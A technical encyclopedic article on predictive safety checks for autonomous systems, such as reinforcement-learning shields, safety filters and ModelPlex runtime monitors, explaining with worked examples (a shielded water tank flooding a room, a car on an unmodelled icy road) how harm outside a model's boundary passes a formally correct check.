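# Failures from consequences outside the boundary of a safety simulator

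## What a predictive safety check is and where its model ends

A predictive safety check forecasts the consequences of a proposed action, and allows, changes or blocks the action before a machine carries it out. Self-driving cars and robots use such checks, and software agents have more recently begun to use them. The forecast comes from a model that covers only certain variables and actors, certain effects of each action, and a certain span of time. The *model boundary* separates what the model represents from what it leaves out. An action can pass the check and still do damage outside this boundary, even if every forecast is correct.

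*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that engineers carefully design and test to yield to pedestrians and obey traffic rules. On the road, it drives through a puddle without slowing down and splashes people on the pavement. Suppose the car checks each manoeuvre by forecasting its own path and the paths of people nearby, and rejects any manoeuvre that brings them too close together. At the puddle, it correctly predicts that nobody will step off the kerb and that it will keep its distance. But its model includes pedestrians only as bodies to avoid and doesn't include water, so it can't predict the splash, however accurate its forecasts are.

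The splash is a *side effect*, a change that an action causes in addition to its intended effect. The *reach* of an action is everything in the world whose state the action changes, directly or through later events. The reach of driving through the puddle includes a stranger's coat, but the model does not include the coat.

### States, actions and policies

Much of the vocabulary for such checks comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, an *action* is something the agent can do in it, and a *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The usual formal description of the environment is a Markov decision process, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write as a tuple:

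$$\mathcal{M} = (S, s_I, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R})$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $s_I$ the initial state and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The transition function $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability $\mathcal{P}(s, a, s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\mathcal{R}$ gives the reward for that step. Only the states, actions and transition probabilities matter for prediction. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This is a strong assumption, and it requires the state to include anything from the past that still affects those probabilities.

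At each step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $r_{t+1}$. The agent tries to learn a policy with the highest expected return, which is a sum of rewards where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. This procedure doesn't keep the agent safe while it learns, since one way to find out that an action is harmful is to try it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add a *shield*, a predictive safety check that permits only the actions it finds safe. They compute the shield in advance from a model and a statement of what counts as unsafe. Control engineers use a similar check called a *safety filter*, which overrides a controller when a predicted safety value falls too low.

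### The four parts of a check

Whatever the field, a predictive check needs a model, a specification, a horizon and a fallback action.

The model supplies the forecast. Engineers may write the model by hand, as a small set of states and rules, or a system may learn it from data. A learned model that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action is called a *world model*. Many world models compress their sensor data into an internal description, the *latent state*, and predict how it changes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of their safety, warns that this compression can lose information about hazards and that what remains may be hard for people to audit.

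The *specification* states which states or events count as unsafe. For a self-driving car, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest staying in the correct lane, never jumping a red light and never exceeding the speed limit. They formally define a safety specification as one where every violation has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. For example, nothing the car does after running a red light undoes the violation. A specification can only use terms that the model supplies, but it can also omit something the model includes. If the engineers had added water to the car's model but no rule about splashing, the check would have forecast the splash and still allowed the car to continue.

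The *horizon* is how far ahead the check predicts, in steps or time. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate its importance with a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to start braking long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet, so the check has to rule out every state from which the car cannot avoid going over.

The *fallback action* is what the system does when the check rejects the proposal, such as stopping, waiting or asking a person. Like any other action, it has consequences. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) addresses the danger that a naively executed fallback creates additional hazards. It proposes planning for a recovery set, a set of states in which the system can remain indefinitely under a simple recovery policy. One such set contains every state with zero altitude and zero velocity, where the vehicle is at rest on the ground.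 The check can account for someone standing on that patch of ground only if its model includes people there.

Control engineers often divide the same machinery differently. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a safety filter as a monitor, a fallback policy and a scheme for intervening. The monitor absorbs the model, the specification and the horizon. In the version that *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) sets out, it reduces them to one number, a safety margin $\Delta(s, a)$. The proposed action goes ahead if

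$$\Delta(s, a) > \Delta_{\min}$$

and otherwise the filter modifies or replaces it. The convenience has a price, because a consequence that the model doesn't represent cannot move the number.

A check's guarantee is therefore conditional: if the model covers what matters and describes it correctly, no specified harm occurs. The theorems are conditional too. For a safety filter, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* requires that the system start in a state that the fallback policy can keep safe, and that the filter reject every action that fails the monitor when the fallback would pass. For a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues require correct behaviour only "in environments that conform to the abstraction", meaning their simplified model of the environment. A proof can show that the guarantee follows from its conditions, but not that those conditions hold in the world. In practice,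 as Wang and colleagues point out, a planner that reports no violations may still be unsafe if its model omits the relevant event.

### Errors and omissions

That condition can fail because the model is wrong about something it represents, or because it doesn't represent the thing at all. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, separates places where models are "explicitly incorrect" from "unmodeled aspects of the world". He was most interested in the latter, because they would remain even if engineers dealt with mistaken models, misspecified goals, operators' errors and cyberattacks. He calls them unknown unknowns. They are unknown to the system, but its designers may know, for example, that puddles splash.

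The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues define reads the actions and a label $f(s)$ instead of the full state $s$. The function $f$ maps the possible states onto a smaller set of labels $L$, and the specification is a rule about sequences of labels and actions.

An *error* lies inside the boundary. The model has the relevant labels but is wrong about which follows which, or how often. For example, it might put the chance of a brake failure at 1 in 100,000 when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. An engineer with enough data can correct that figure without changing the rest of the model.

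An *omission* is a pair of states, a harmful one $s'$ and a harmless one $s$, that have the same label, $f(s) = f(s')$. For example, a pedestrian is soaked in $s'$ and dry in $s$. If the labels before and after are also the same, the shield receives identical input and has to give the same answer. The specification also can't forbid one state without forbidding the other. Fixing this requires enlarging $L$; more data about how labels follow one another won't help.

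Errors and omissions also differ in how they can be detected. When the model is wrong about an event it represents, observations tend to disagree with the forecast eventually. An omission produces such a disagreement only if the missing thing affects something the model does contain. A car's model may leave out ice, but ice lengthens the braking distance, which the car can measure, so a careful monitor could notice the discrepancy. A wet coat changes nothing the car measures, so the check's records show the drive through the puddle as a success.

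### Five kinds of gap

Model boundaries fall short in five recurrent ways, and a single accident can involve several of them.

A *missing variable* is a feature of the situation that the state doesn't record. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. A floor map that marks each patch only as clean or dirty would not distinguish the faeces from dust. Learned models are prone to missing variables because training for a task tends to preserve what the task needs. Wang and colleagues note that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

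A *missing effect* occurs when the model includes the objects but omits something an action does to them. Self-driving cars in Boston, instructed not to hit obstacles, stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. The cars' software did not model how edging forward startles birds into moving, and the developers later added this. The omission made the cars too cautious, but when the missing effect is harmful, the safety check allows the action.

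A *missing actor or coupling* is a person, machine or connection that is outside the model but responds to the action. For example, a program might check each stock-market order against current prices without modeling how other trading programs will react. Each order may look harmless on its own. Dietterich cites market instability in which automated trading magnified the swings.

If the *horizon is too short*, the forecast ends before the harm occurs. Suppose the car from the cliff example is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs $20^2 / (2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. If a check that looks one second ahead runs when the car is 30 metres from the edge, it predicts that the car will still be 10 metres from the edge and passes the action, even though no action can save the car at that point.

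The last gap is an *uncovered region*, where the situation is *out-of-distribution*, or unlike the data from which the model learned, so its predictions have little support. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the problem emerged only after the product was in use in Asia. A model fitted to homes where people sleep in beds would have had little chance to learn the difference between hair and dust. The result is an error, since such a model may be able to represent the right forecast and still return a wrong one. Like an omission, though, it is easy to miss, because the model still returns a forecast, and Wang and colleagues caution that its estimates of its own uncertainty can also degrade when the data shift.

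### The frame, qualification and ramification problems

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the *frame problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, logic alone yields its new position but not its new colour, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving it changed its colour. One can add a statement for each property that each action leaves alone, but with $M$ actions and $N$ properties that takes almost $M \times N$ statements. Researchers turned to a default, under which a property stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the technical problem is now more or less solved. But the default also lets omissions into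 a forecast unnoticed. If a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates only the cup's position, its forecast will leave a spoon that was resting in the cup where it was, although the spoon has moved too. The wider, philosophical frame problem is how a robot could ever determine that it had revised everything its action affected, and it remains open.

There are two companion problems. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. To start, a car needs fuel and a charged battery, but also, in a well-known example that Dietterich repeats, no potato in the tail pipe. The *ramification problem* is about indirect effects. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) describes someone flicking a switch that turns off a light. Someone then stumbles against a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire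 alarm. Writing every such outcome into the description of the action soon becomes unmanageable. For a switch that belongs to $n$ sub-circuits, each with one further switch and a bulb, Thielscher counts $2^{n+1}$ separate laws, or 2,048 when $n$ is 10. His solution chains together small causal rules, such as "closing this switch turns on the light, provided the other switch is closed". This handles long chains well, but only among the variables somebody has chosen to include, so it can't predict that the chair will fall if the chair isn't in the model. *ProRAC* (2025) tested language models on reasoning about actions and traced their mistakes to the same three problems, including overlooked indirect effects.

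Even if a complete model were possible, Dietterich argues, it would be a bad idea. He summarises the theory of machine learning in a rough proportion:

$$\text{error rate} \propto \frac{\text{model complexity}}{\text{training data size}}$$

A model of every aspect of the world would be so complex that learning it would take an enormous amount of data. With less data, it would make more errors about the things it represents, so widening the boundary to fix omissions can introduce errors elsewhere in the model. Designers therefore have to choose what to include, and early AI gave them little guidance, though methods for choosing came later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* describes the usual practice as picking a small set of variables that seem important, much as a statistician does, and its author knows of no systematic account in the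 AI literature of how to pick them.

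## A shielded water tank: a guarantee that holds inside its model

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot water tank to explain shields. A valve controls the inflow: between 1 and 2 litres enter each second while it is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre leaves each second, whatever the controller does. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but the engineers don't know the exact relationship, so a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn when to open and close the valve. While it learns, the tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also stay in each new setting for at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears it out.

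### Building the shield

The engineers first write the specification in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events. The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step", with one step per second. The tank has four rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(level > 0)\\
&\mathbf{G}(level < 100)\\
&\mathbf{G}\big((open \wedge \mathbf{X}\,close) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,close \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,close)\big)\\
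&\mathbf{G}\big((close \wedge \mathbf{X}\,open) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,open \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,open)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Under the third rule, a valve that is open at one step and closed at the next must stay closed for two more steps, or three seconds in all. The fourth rule is the same for opening. A standard algorithm turns these rules into a *safety automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that follows a run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. It needs only three labels for the water level: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres.

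The engineers also need an abstraction of the environment, which describes how the level can change. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, reuse the tank and write the change in whole litres:

$$s' = \max\{0,\ \min\{s + n - m,\ 100\}\}$$

Here $s$ is the current level and $s'$ is the next one. The inflow $n$ is 1 or 2 when the valve is open and 0 when it is closed, and the outflow $m$ is 0 or 1. The shield does not need probabilities for these values because it must work for all of them.

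An algorithm then combines the two automata into a *safety game* between the environment and the controller. In each round, the environment picks the next label and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. The tank's game has 602 states: 600 ordinary ones, the error state, and a "paradise state" for runs that depart from the abstraction.

Next, the algorithm computes the *winning region* $W$, the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, however the environment plays. It works backwards, discarding every state from which the environment can force the game into the error state or into a state it has already discarded, until nothing more drops out. Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second. With an inflow of 2 and no outflow the tank would reach 100, so this state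 is lost. A tank at 96 litres with two more seconds to go is therefore lost too, and opening the valve at 94 litres is unsafe. At 93 litres it is safe, because even the worst case stays within the limit:

$$93 + 3 \times 2 = 99$$

Closing the valve commits the tank to three seconds without inflow. At 4 litres, the worst case is

$$4 - 3 \times 1 = 1$$

which is just enough. These are the thresholds that Alshiekh and colleagues report. The shield won't open the valve above 93 litres, and when the tank runs low it opens the valve and keeps it open until the level is back to 4.

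If $g$ is the current state of the game, $l$ the current label and $\delta$ the function that gives the next state, the shield permits the actions

$$\lambda(g, l) = \{a \in \mathcal{A} \mid \delta(g, l, a) \in W\}$$

A *preemptive* shield gives this list to the agent, which picks from it. A *post-posed* shield waits for the agent's choice and replaces it only if it is not on the list. If the agent submits a ranking of actions instead, the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. Post-posed shields work even with an agent that has finished learning and takes no account of the shield. However, an agent that trains with one may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

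Computing a post-posed shield for the tank took less than a second. Agents learned an optimal policy with or without the shield, but shielded agents learned it sooner.

### What the theorem guarantees

If the abstraction is faithful, the theorem guarantees that the labels and actions satisfy the specification in every run that the environment, the agent and the shield can produce together. It also guarantees that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. An abstraction is faithful if it allows every sequence of labels and actions that can occur in the real environment. It may also allow sequences that never occur, which can only make the shield more cautious. The proof uses the fact that the shield never leaves the winning region, so a run can break a rule only after doing something that the abstraction excludes.

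Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits both the abstraction and the run so far could cause a rule violation, whatever the agent did afterwards.

The shield uses a paradise state to handle unfaithful abstractions. Suppose the abstraction allows at most 2 litres to enter in one second, but a faulty inlet adds 10. The game moves to the paradise state, which counts as a win for the controller and which no action can leave. From then on the shield permits every action, including opening the valve of a nearly full tank. This is consistent with the theorem, but an engineer would probably prefer an alarm, which a separate runtime check could raise at the same moment.

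### A flood that the shield approves

Now suppose the outlet pipe has come loose, and the water leaving the tank runs onto the floor of a 20-square-metre room with no drain. The tank holds 50 litres, the valve is open, and 1 litre enters and 1 litre leaves every second.

Each second, the shield checks whether the valve may stay open. In the worst case the level rises to 52 litres, and from there the controller can still close the valve without the tank running dry. The shield approves. A second later the level is 50 again and the calculation is the same. After an hour the shield has approved 3,600 decisions, and 3,600 litres have run onto the floor:

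$$\frac{3.6\ \text{m}^3}{20\ \text{m}^2} = 0.18\ \text{m}$$

The water in the room is 18 centimetres deep. The equation for the tank represents that water only as $-m$, and the model doesn't track it after it leaves the tank.

The theorem still holds. The abstraction is faithful because the flooded room produces the same sequences of labels and actions as a dry one, and the run satisfies all four rules. The tank's water level never changes unexpectedly, so the game never enters the paradise state, and a runtime check would find nothing wrong, just as with the pedestrian's wet coat.

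The shield can prevent the agent from limiting the flood. Suppose the agent closes the valve at 50 litres. After 49 seconds only 1 litre remains, and the shield opens the valve to stop the tank running dry. If 1 litre then enters and 1 litre leaves each second, the level never gets back to 4 litres, so the shield never allows the valve to close again.

Adding the floor to the model would not fix this on its own. Let $w$ be the amount of water on the floor, with $w' = w + m$, and add a rule that $w$ must stay below 200 litres. The environment can choose an outflow of 1 litre every second. The controller must keep refilling the tank to stop it running dry, and the floor reaches its limit after 200 seconds. The controller loses from every starting level, so no shield exists. The engineers would have to relax a rule or give the controller another action, such as closing the outlet.

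One of the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues tested has a comparable gap. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine has to collect divers, surface before its oxygen runs out, and avoid or destroy objects. The shield's two rules are about when to surface. The agent never broke them, but the shield did not protect it from the objects, and the agent performed the same as it did without a shield.

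### Shields that allow some risk

The tank's shield blocks any action that might lead to a violation, however unlikely. Where every action carries a small risk, such a shield would block almost everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits action $a$ if

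$$\delta \cdot \text{val}(a) \leq \text{optval}$$

where $\text{val}(a)$ is the lowest achievable probability of a violation after taking $a$, $\text{optval}$ is the same figure for the safest action, and $\delta$ is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield tolerates up to twice the minimum risk. That means 2% where the safest action carries a risk of 1%, but 80% where the safest action carries a risk of 40%.

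Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed threshold instead. They define the risk of an action over a horizon of $h$ steps as

$$\text{risk}(s, a) = \sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s, a, s') \cdot V(s', h-1)$$

where $V(s', h-1)$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$ in the remaining steps. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a place where even the best policy fails 30% of the time, and is otherwise harmless. Its risk is $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$, and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits it. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

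Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. An agent that takes 20 independent actions with a 5% risk each has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of at least one violation. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that even with a perfect model, no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and allow every policy that respects it. In their example, the agent reaches one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and a fatal one. The total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in a fatal action. The shield sees only the state that the agent reaches, so to guarantee the limit it must block the fatal action in at least one state. This also blocks the acceptable policy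 that takes the fatal action only there.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees the limit alone, for environments with known safety dynamics, meaning the part of the transition function that matters for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to unknown probabilities. It uses sampled transitions to compute a set of values that contains the true probabilities with high confidence, and the shield assumes the worst values in the set. The shield also tracks how much risk the rest of the run may still take. In the paper's tests, some shields built on single best estimates violated the safety limit.

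Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, update the shield while the agent is still learning. Suppose the risk of an action, estimated from the data, is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and permits it, which lets the agent collect more data.

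These methods correct errors in the probabilities but do not add missing states or transitions. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the engineers know all the states and which transitions are possible, and their model sets the probability of every other transition to zero. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a "fixed and assumed correct" abstraction as a key limitation of existing shields.

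### Generating the model from the simulator

Writing a model by hand takes effort and expertise, which is one reason few reinforcement-learning projects use shields. Pranger and Könighofer automate this step for MiniGridSafe, their extension of MiniGrid, a popular library of small grid worlds. MiniGridSafe adds slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and opponents that patrol or chase the agent. A single command translates any such world into PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, so the user doesn't have to write or even read the model. Their software then computes the shield from that model.

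In one test, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents fell in only a few times during training, while unshielded agents kept falling in until the end. In another test, the agent had to evade an opponent. The shield used a threshold of zero and assumed the worst possible behaviour from the opponent. Shielded agents soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while unshielded agents never learned to evade the opponent effectively.

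Automatic translation removes a source of error, since the model can no longer differ from the simulator. If the agent will only ever act in the simulator, the model then matches its whole environment. If the agent will later control a real machine, the model still omits whatever the simulator omits. A simulator of the water tank that leaves out the floor would yield a model without a floor. Tests in the simulator could not expose the omission, because the shield and its test environment would share it. An engineer who writes the model separately may think of something that the simulator lacks.

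A more complete simulator might not help, because Pranger and Könighofer keep only the features that matter to the specification so that the computation stays manageable. If no rule mentions water on the floor, the shield's model omits the floor even if the simulator represents it in detail. This omission matters little in simple grid worlds, but the researchers plan similar translations for Isaac Lab, a robotics library, where the difference between simulator and world is much larger.

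### When the agent sees only part of the state

So far we have assumed that the current state is known, but an agent's sensors often leave several possibilities open. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, handle this by tracking the *belief support*, the set of all states that fit the observations and actions so far. Their shield permits an action only if it is safe from every state in the set. Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

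They prove how accurate that knowledge has to be. If the specification only lists states to avoid, the model must include every transition that happens, though it may also include some that never do. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the model must have exactly the right transitions. Without this accuracy, hard guarantees are in general impossible.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) make such shields practical for larger environments by computing them in pieces. Across their experiments, unshielded agents averaged 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, while shielded agents had none. They warn that a shielded agent may still violate the specification if the model has the wrong structure. Their experiments don't measure how often this happens, but one of their grid worlds shows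 how it could. Each move takes the agent one cell, but with probability 0.1 it slips and moves two. All ordinary cells look the same to the agent.

Suppose the engineers forget about slipping. The agent starts in column 1 of a corridor, with a trap in column 4, and moves right. The model now places it in column 2, although it may be in column 3. A second move to the right looks perfectly safe, since the model expects it to end in column 3. In fact the agent lands in the trap if it slips on exactly one of the two moves:

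$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

The shield approved an action sequence with an 18% chance of disaster and computed the risk as zero. With a model that included slipping, it would have kept both columns in the belief support and blocked the second move. The missing transition causes two errors here, because the shield uses the model both to estimate where the agent is and to predict where it will go.

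### Shields learned from experience

If nobody can supply a model, one can be learned while the agent explores. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) starts from a model with a single state that every action leads back to, so the first shield permits everything. After every 1,000 episodes, a new model is learned from all the runs so far and a new shield is computed from it. During training, untried actions are assumed to be harmless. Assuming they are harmful would be safer but would stop the agent from exploring, so the paper recommends doing so only for the final shield.

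The agent therefore has to have some accidents first. Tappler and colleagues tested the method on grids with slippery tiles and pits. On one mid-sized grid, the agents fell into pits in almost every episode at first. Those with a learned shield began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and those without one took roughly twice as long. On another type of grid, where the best routes ran further from the pits, the shield made hardly any difference.

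Waga and colleagues' learned shields can block some actions before the agent has tried them. Their algorithm merges situations that have led to similar results, so a crash in one situation can count as evidence about similar ones. If it merges situations too readily, the shield blocks harmless actions and the agent learns less. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour fell from 6,996 to 5,623. In a car-racing game, it fell by about 77%. Waga and colleagues prove safety only in the limit, after the agent has explored every action the shield allows, and only if episodes are long enough to reach every state.

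Both methods learn which labels follow which, but people choose the labels. In the pit grids, Tappler and colleagues label each position only with its terrain type and the directions of any adjacent pits. For the water tank, Waga and colleagues count an episode as undesired if the tank becomes empty or full or if the valve switches too often. A shield learning from a tank in the flooded room would therefore record every episode with a steady level as a success, and more experience would only strengthen the evidence that leaving the valve open is safe.

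## A controller with several candidate models and a runtime check

A shield's guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. A machine can test part of that condition while it runs by comparing its sensor readings after each action with what the model permits. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such a test from the safety proof. They work with hybrid systems, which combine a control program that acts at intervals with differential equations for the physics in between.

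### Deriving the test from the proof

The running example is another water tank, whose level must stay between 0 and a maximum $m$. The controller measures the level $x$ at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds and picks a net flow $f$. The model allows any flow from $-1$ up to $(m-x)/\varepsilon$, so the tank cannot pass its maximum before the next measurement. A theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs, confirms that every run of this model is safe.

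The test then has to establish only that the machine's latest step belongs to one of those runs. In other words, does the model have at least one run that leads from the previous measured state to the current one? Searching for such a run on board would be too slow, so the theorem prover simplifies the question in advance. It keeps a single pass through the control loop, replaces the controller's free choice with "some flow within the limits", solves the differential equation to get $x + ft$, and substitutes the measured values. What it cannot prove for all values remains as plain arithmetic. With a plus sign for values at the end of the step, the test for the tank is

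$$\begin{aligned}
&-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+ t^+,\\
&0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad x^+ \ge 0
\end{aligned}$$

If a tank has a maximum of 100 litres, currently holds 90 and is measured every 2 seconds, the flow limit is $(100-90)/2 = 5$ litres per second. A chosen flow of 3 is below that limit and should bring the level to 96 by the next measurement. If the sensor then reads 96, the step passes and the proof applies to it. A reading of 97 means something outside the model has happened, and a fallback action takes over, such as draining the tank. A practical version leaves some slack for sensor noise and small disturbances.

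Mitsch and Platzer build three tests of this kind. The *controller monitor* checks a proposed action before the machine carries it out. The *model monitor*, shown above, checks the whole step afterwards. In a simulation with a 2-second cycle, the controller monitor caught an excessive inflow at 4 seconds. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an extra inflow that was not in the model raised the level, and the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds. The controller monitor alone would have missed it because the controller had chosen a permitted flow.

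The fallback worked in the simulation because the tank had enough room left, but it might not work with a fuller tank. If the tank holds 90 litres and the controller chooses the largest permitted flow, 5 litres per second, a faulty valve that adds another 0.5 litres per second brings the level to 101 litres after 2 seconds. The model monitor then reports the problem only after the tank has exceeded its 100-litre limit. If the rim is also at 100 litres, the extra litre overflows, the sensor reads the 100 litres that the model predicts, and the step passes the check.

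The third test, the *prediction monitor*, deals with late detection by assuming a bound on how far reality can depart from the model. If the disturbance is at most 0.5 litres per second, the flow has to satisfy

$$90 + 2\,(f + 0.5) \le 100$$

which lowers the limit from 5 to 4.5. This restores the guarantee, provided the bound is right. Without a bound, Mitsch and Platzer promise only that the fallback will start at the earliest sample that shows a deviation, as a best effort. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends the method to machines whose sensors see only part of the state, notes that the model would allow a recovery if the fallback stepped in at the start of the violation. A periodic test can't promise that.

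### What the test cannot notice

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents ModelPlex as the way to carry a proof over from a model to a real machine. The proof carries over only for the variables in the test, which for the tank are the level, the flow and the time. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the test stays valid while variables that are irrelevant to the model and its safety condition, such as the water's temperature, change arbitrarily. This is useful because otherwise a change in temperature might trigger the fallback. But water on the floor is also outside the model, so the test doesn't check for it either.

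A test that tolerates disturbances can also discard evidence that the machine does measure. One version of the tank's model lets the water drain faster than the controller intends, even through a leak, because a falling level cannot cause an overflow. If the outlet pipe were loose, the strict test would detect that the level was too low and call the fallback, but the tolerant test would accept the same reading and the water would keep running into the room.

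### Keeping several models

When a test fails, the machine knows that its model is wrong but has nothing to put in its place. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. Their algorithm wraps around any reinforcement-learning method and repeats these steps:

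1. Compare the last observed transition with each candidate, and delete every candidate whose model monitor rejects it.
2. List the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining candidates accept.
3. Let the learning agent choose an action from that list.
4. Carry out the action, observe the new state and reward, and update the agent.

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Once a second it either holds its speed or brakes. One of the paper's braking models requires the distance to the obstacle to exceed $v^2/2B$, where $v$ is the speed and $B$ the braking deceleration. The engineers don't know how slippery the road is, so they supply three candidate models.

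| Candidate | $B$ (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Speed after braking for 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 | 25 m | 12 m/s |
| Wet | 5 | 40 m | 15 m/s |
| Icy | 2 | 100 m | 18 m/s |

At 150 metres the car may hold its speed for another second, since it will still have 130 metres left and would need only 100 to stop even under the icy candidate. At 130 metres it may do so again. At 110 metres, another second would leave 90 metres, which is enough to stop under the dry and wet candidates but not under the icy one, so the car has to brake.

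A second later the car's speed is 15 metres per second. Only the wet candidate predicted this, so the algorithm deletes the other two. The car has covered 17.5 metres while braking and is now 92.5 metres from the obstacle. Under the wet candidate it needs $15^2/(2 \times 5) = 22.5$ metres to stop, so it can hold its speed for four more seconds. With the icy candidate still in the set, it would have had to brake after two seconds.

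Holding a steady speed gave the car no information about the road, because all three candidates predict the same result. Fulton and Platzer also give an active version of the algorithm, which sometimes requires an action that will distinguish the candidates, such as tapping the brakes early. They prove that this version eventually eliminates every wrong candidate if, in every state, there is an action for each wrong candidate that is safe according to all the candidates and would show that candidate to be wrong.

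### The accurate model has to be in the set

The safety theorem assumes that at least one of the initial candidates is accurate, meaning that its proof is valid and that the candidate allows every transition the environment can produce after an action it permits. No observation ever contradicts this candidate, so the algorithm never deletes it. Every action on the list is safe under that candidate, so every state the machine reaches is safe.

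Now let the road be slightly worse than the icy candidate assumes, with a true deceleration of 1.6. The car needs 125 metres to stop. At 130 metres it should brake, but all three candidates let it continue to 110 metres, and from there it hits the obstacle even if it brakes the whole way:

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 1.6 \times 110} \approx 6.9\ \text{m/s}$$

That is about 25 kilometres per hour. After the first second of braking, the car's speed is 18.4, which matches none of the predictions, so with exact monitors the algorithm deletes all three candidates. The published algorithm then allows every action, including holding speed, because an action only has to be safe under the remaining candidates and none remain. The shield's paradise state had the same flaw. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that an accurate candidate survives, so an engineer would have to add a rule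 for an empty set.

An accurate candidate can also become inaccurate later. After the algorithm has settled on the wet-road candidate, the car holds 15 metres per second until it is 32.5 metres from the obstacle. If it then meets ice, it needs 56.25 metres to stop. The icy candidate would have prevented the collision, but the algorithm has already deleted it and never restores deleted candidates.

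Adding more candidates would not help if they all leave out the same thing. If a lorry is following close behind and each candidate contains only the road ahead, they will all predict that braking hard is safe. Other methods that compare models share this weakness, including Bayesian proposals for checking advanced AI and methods that measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ.

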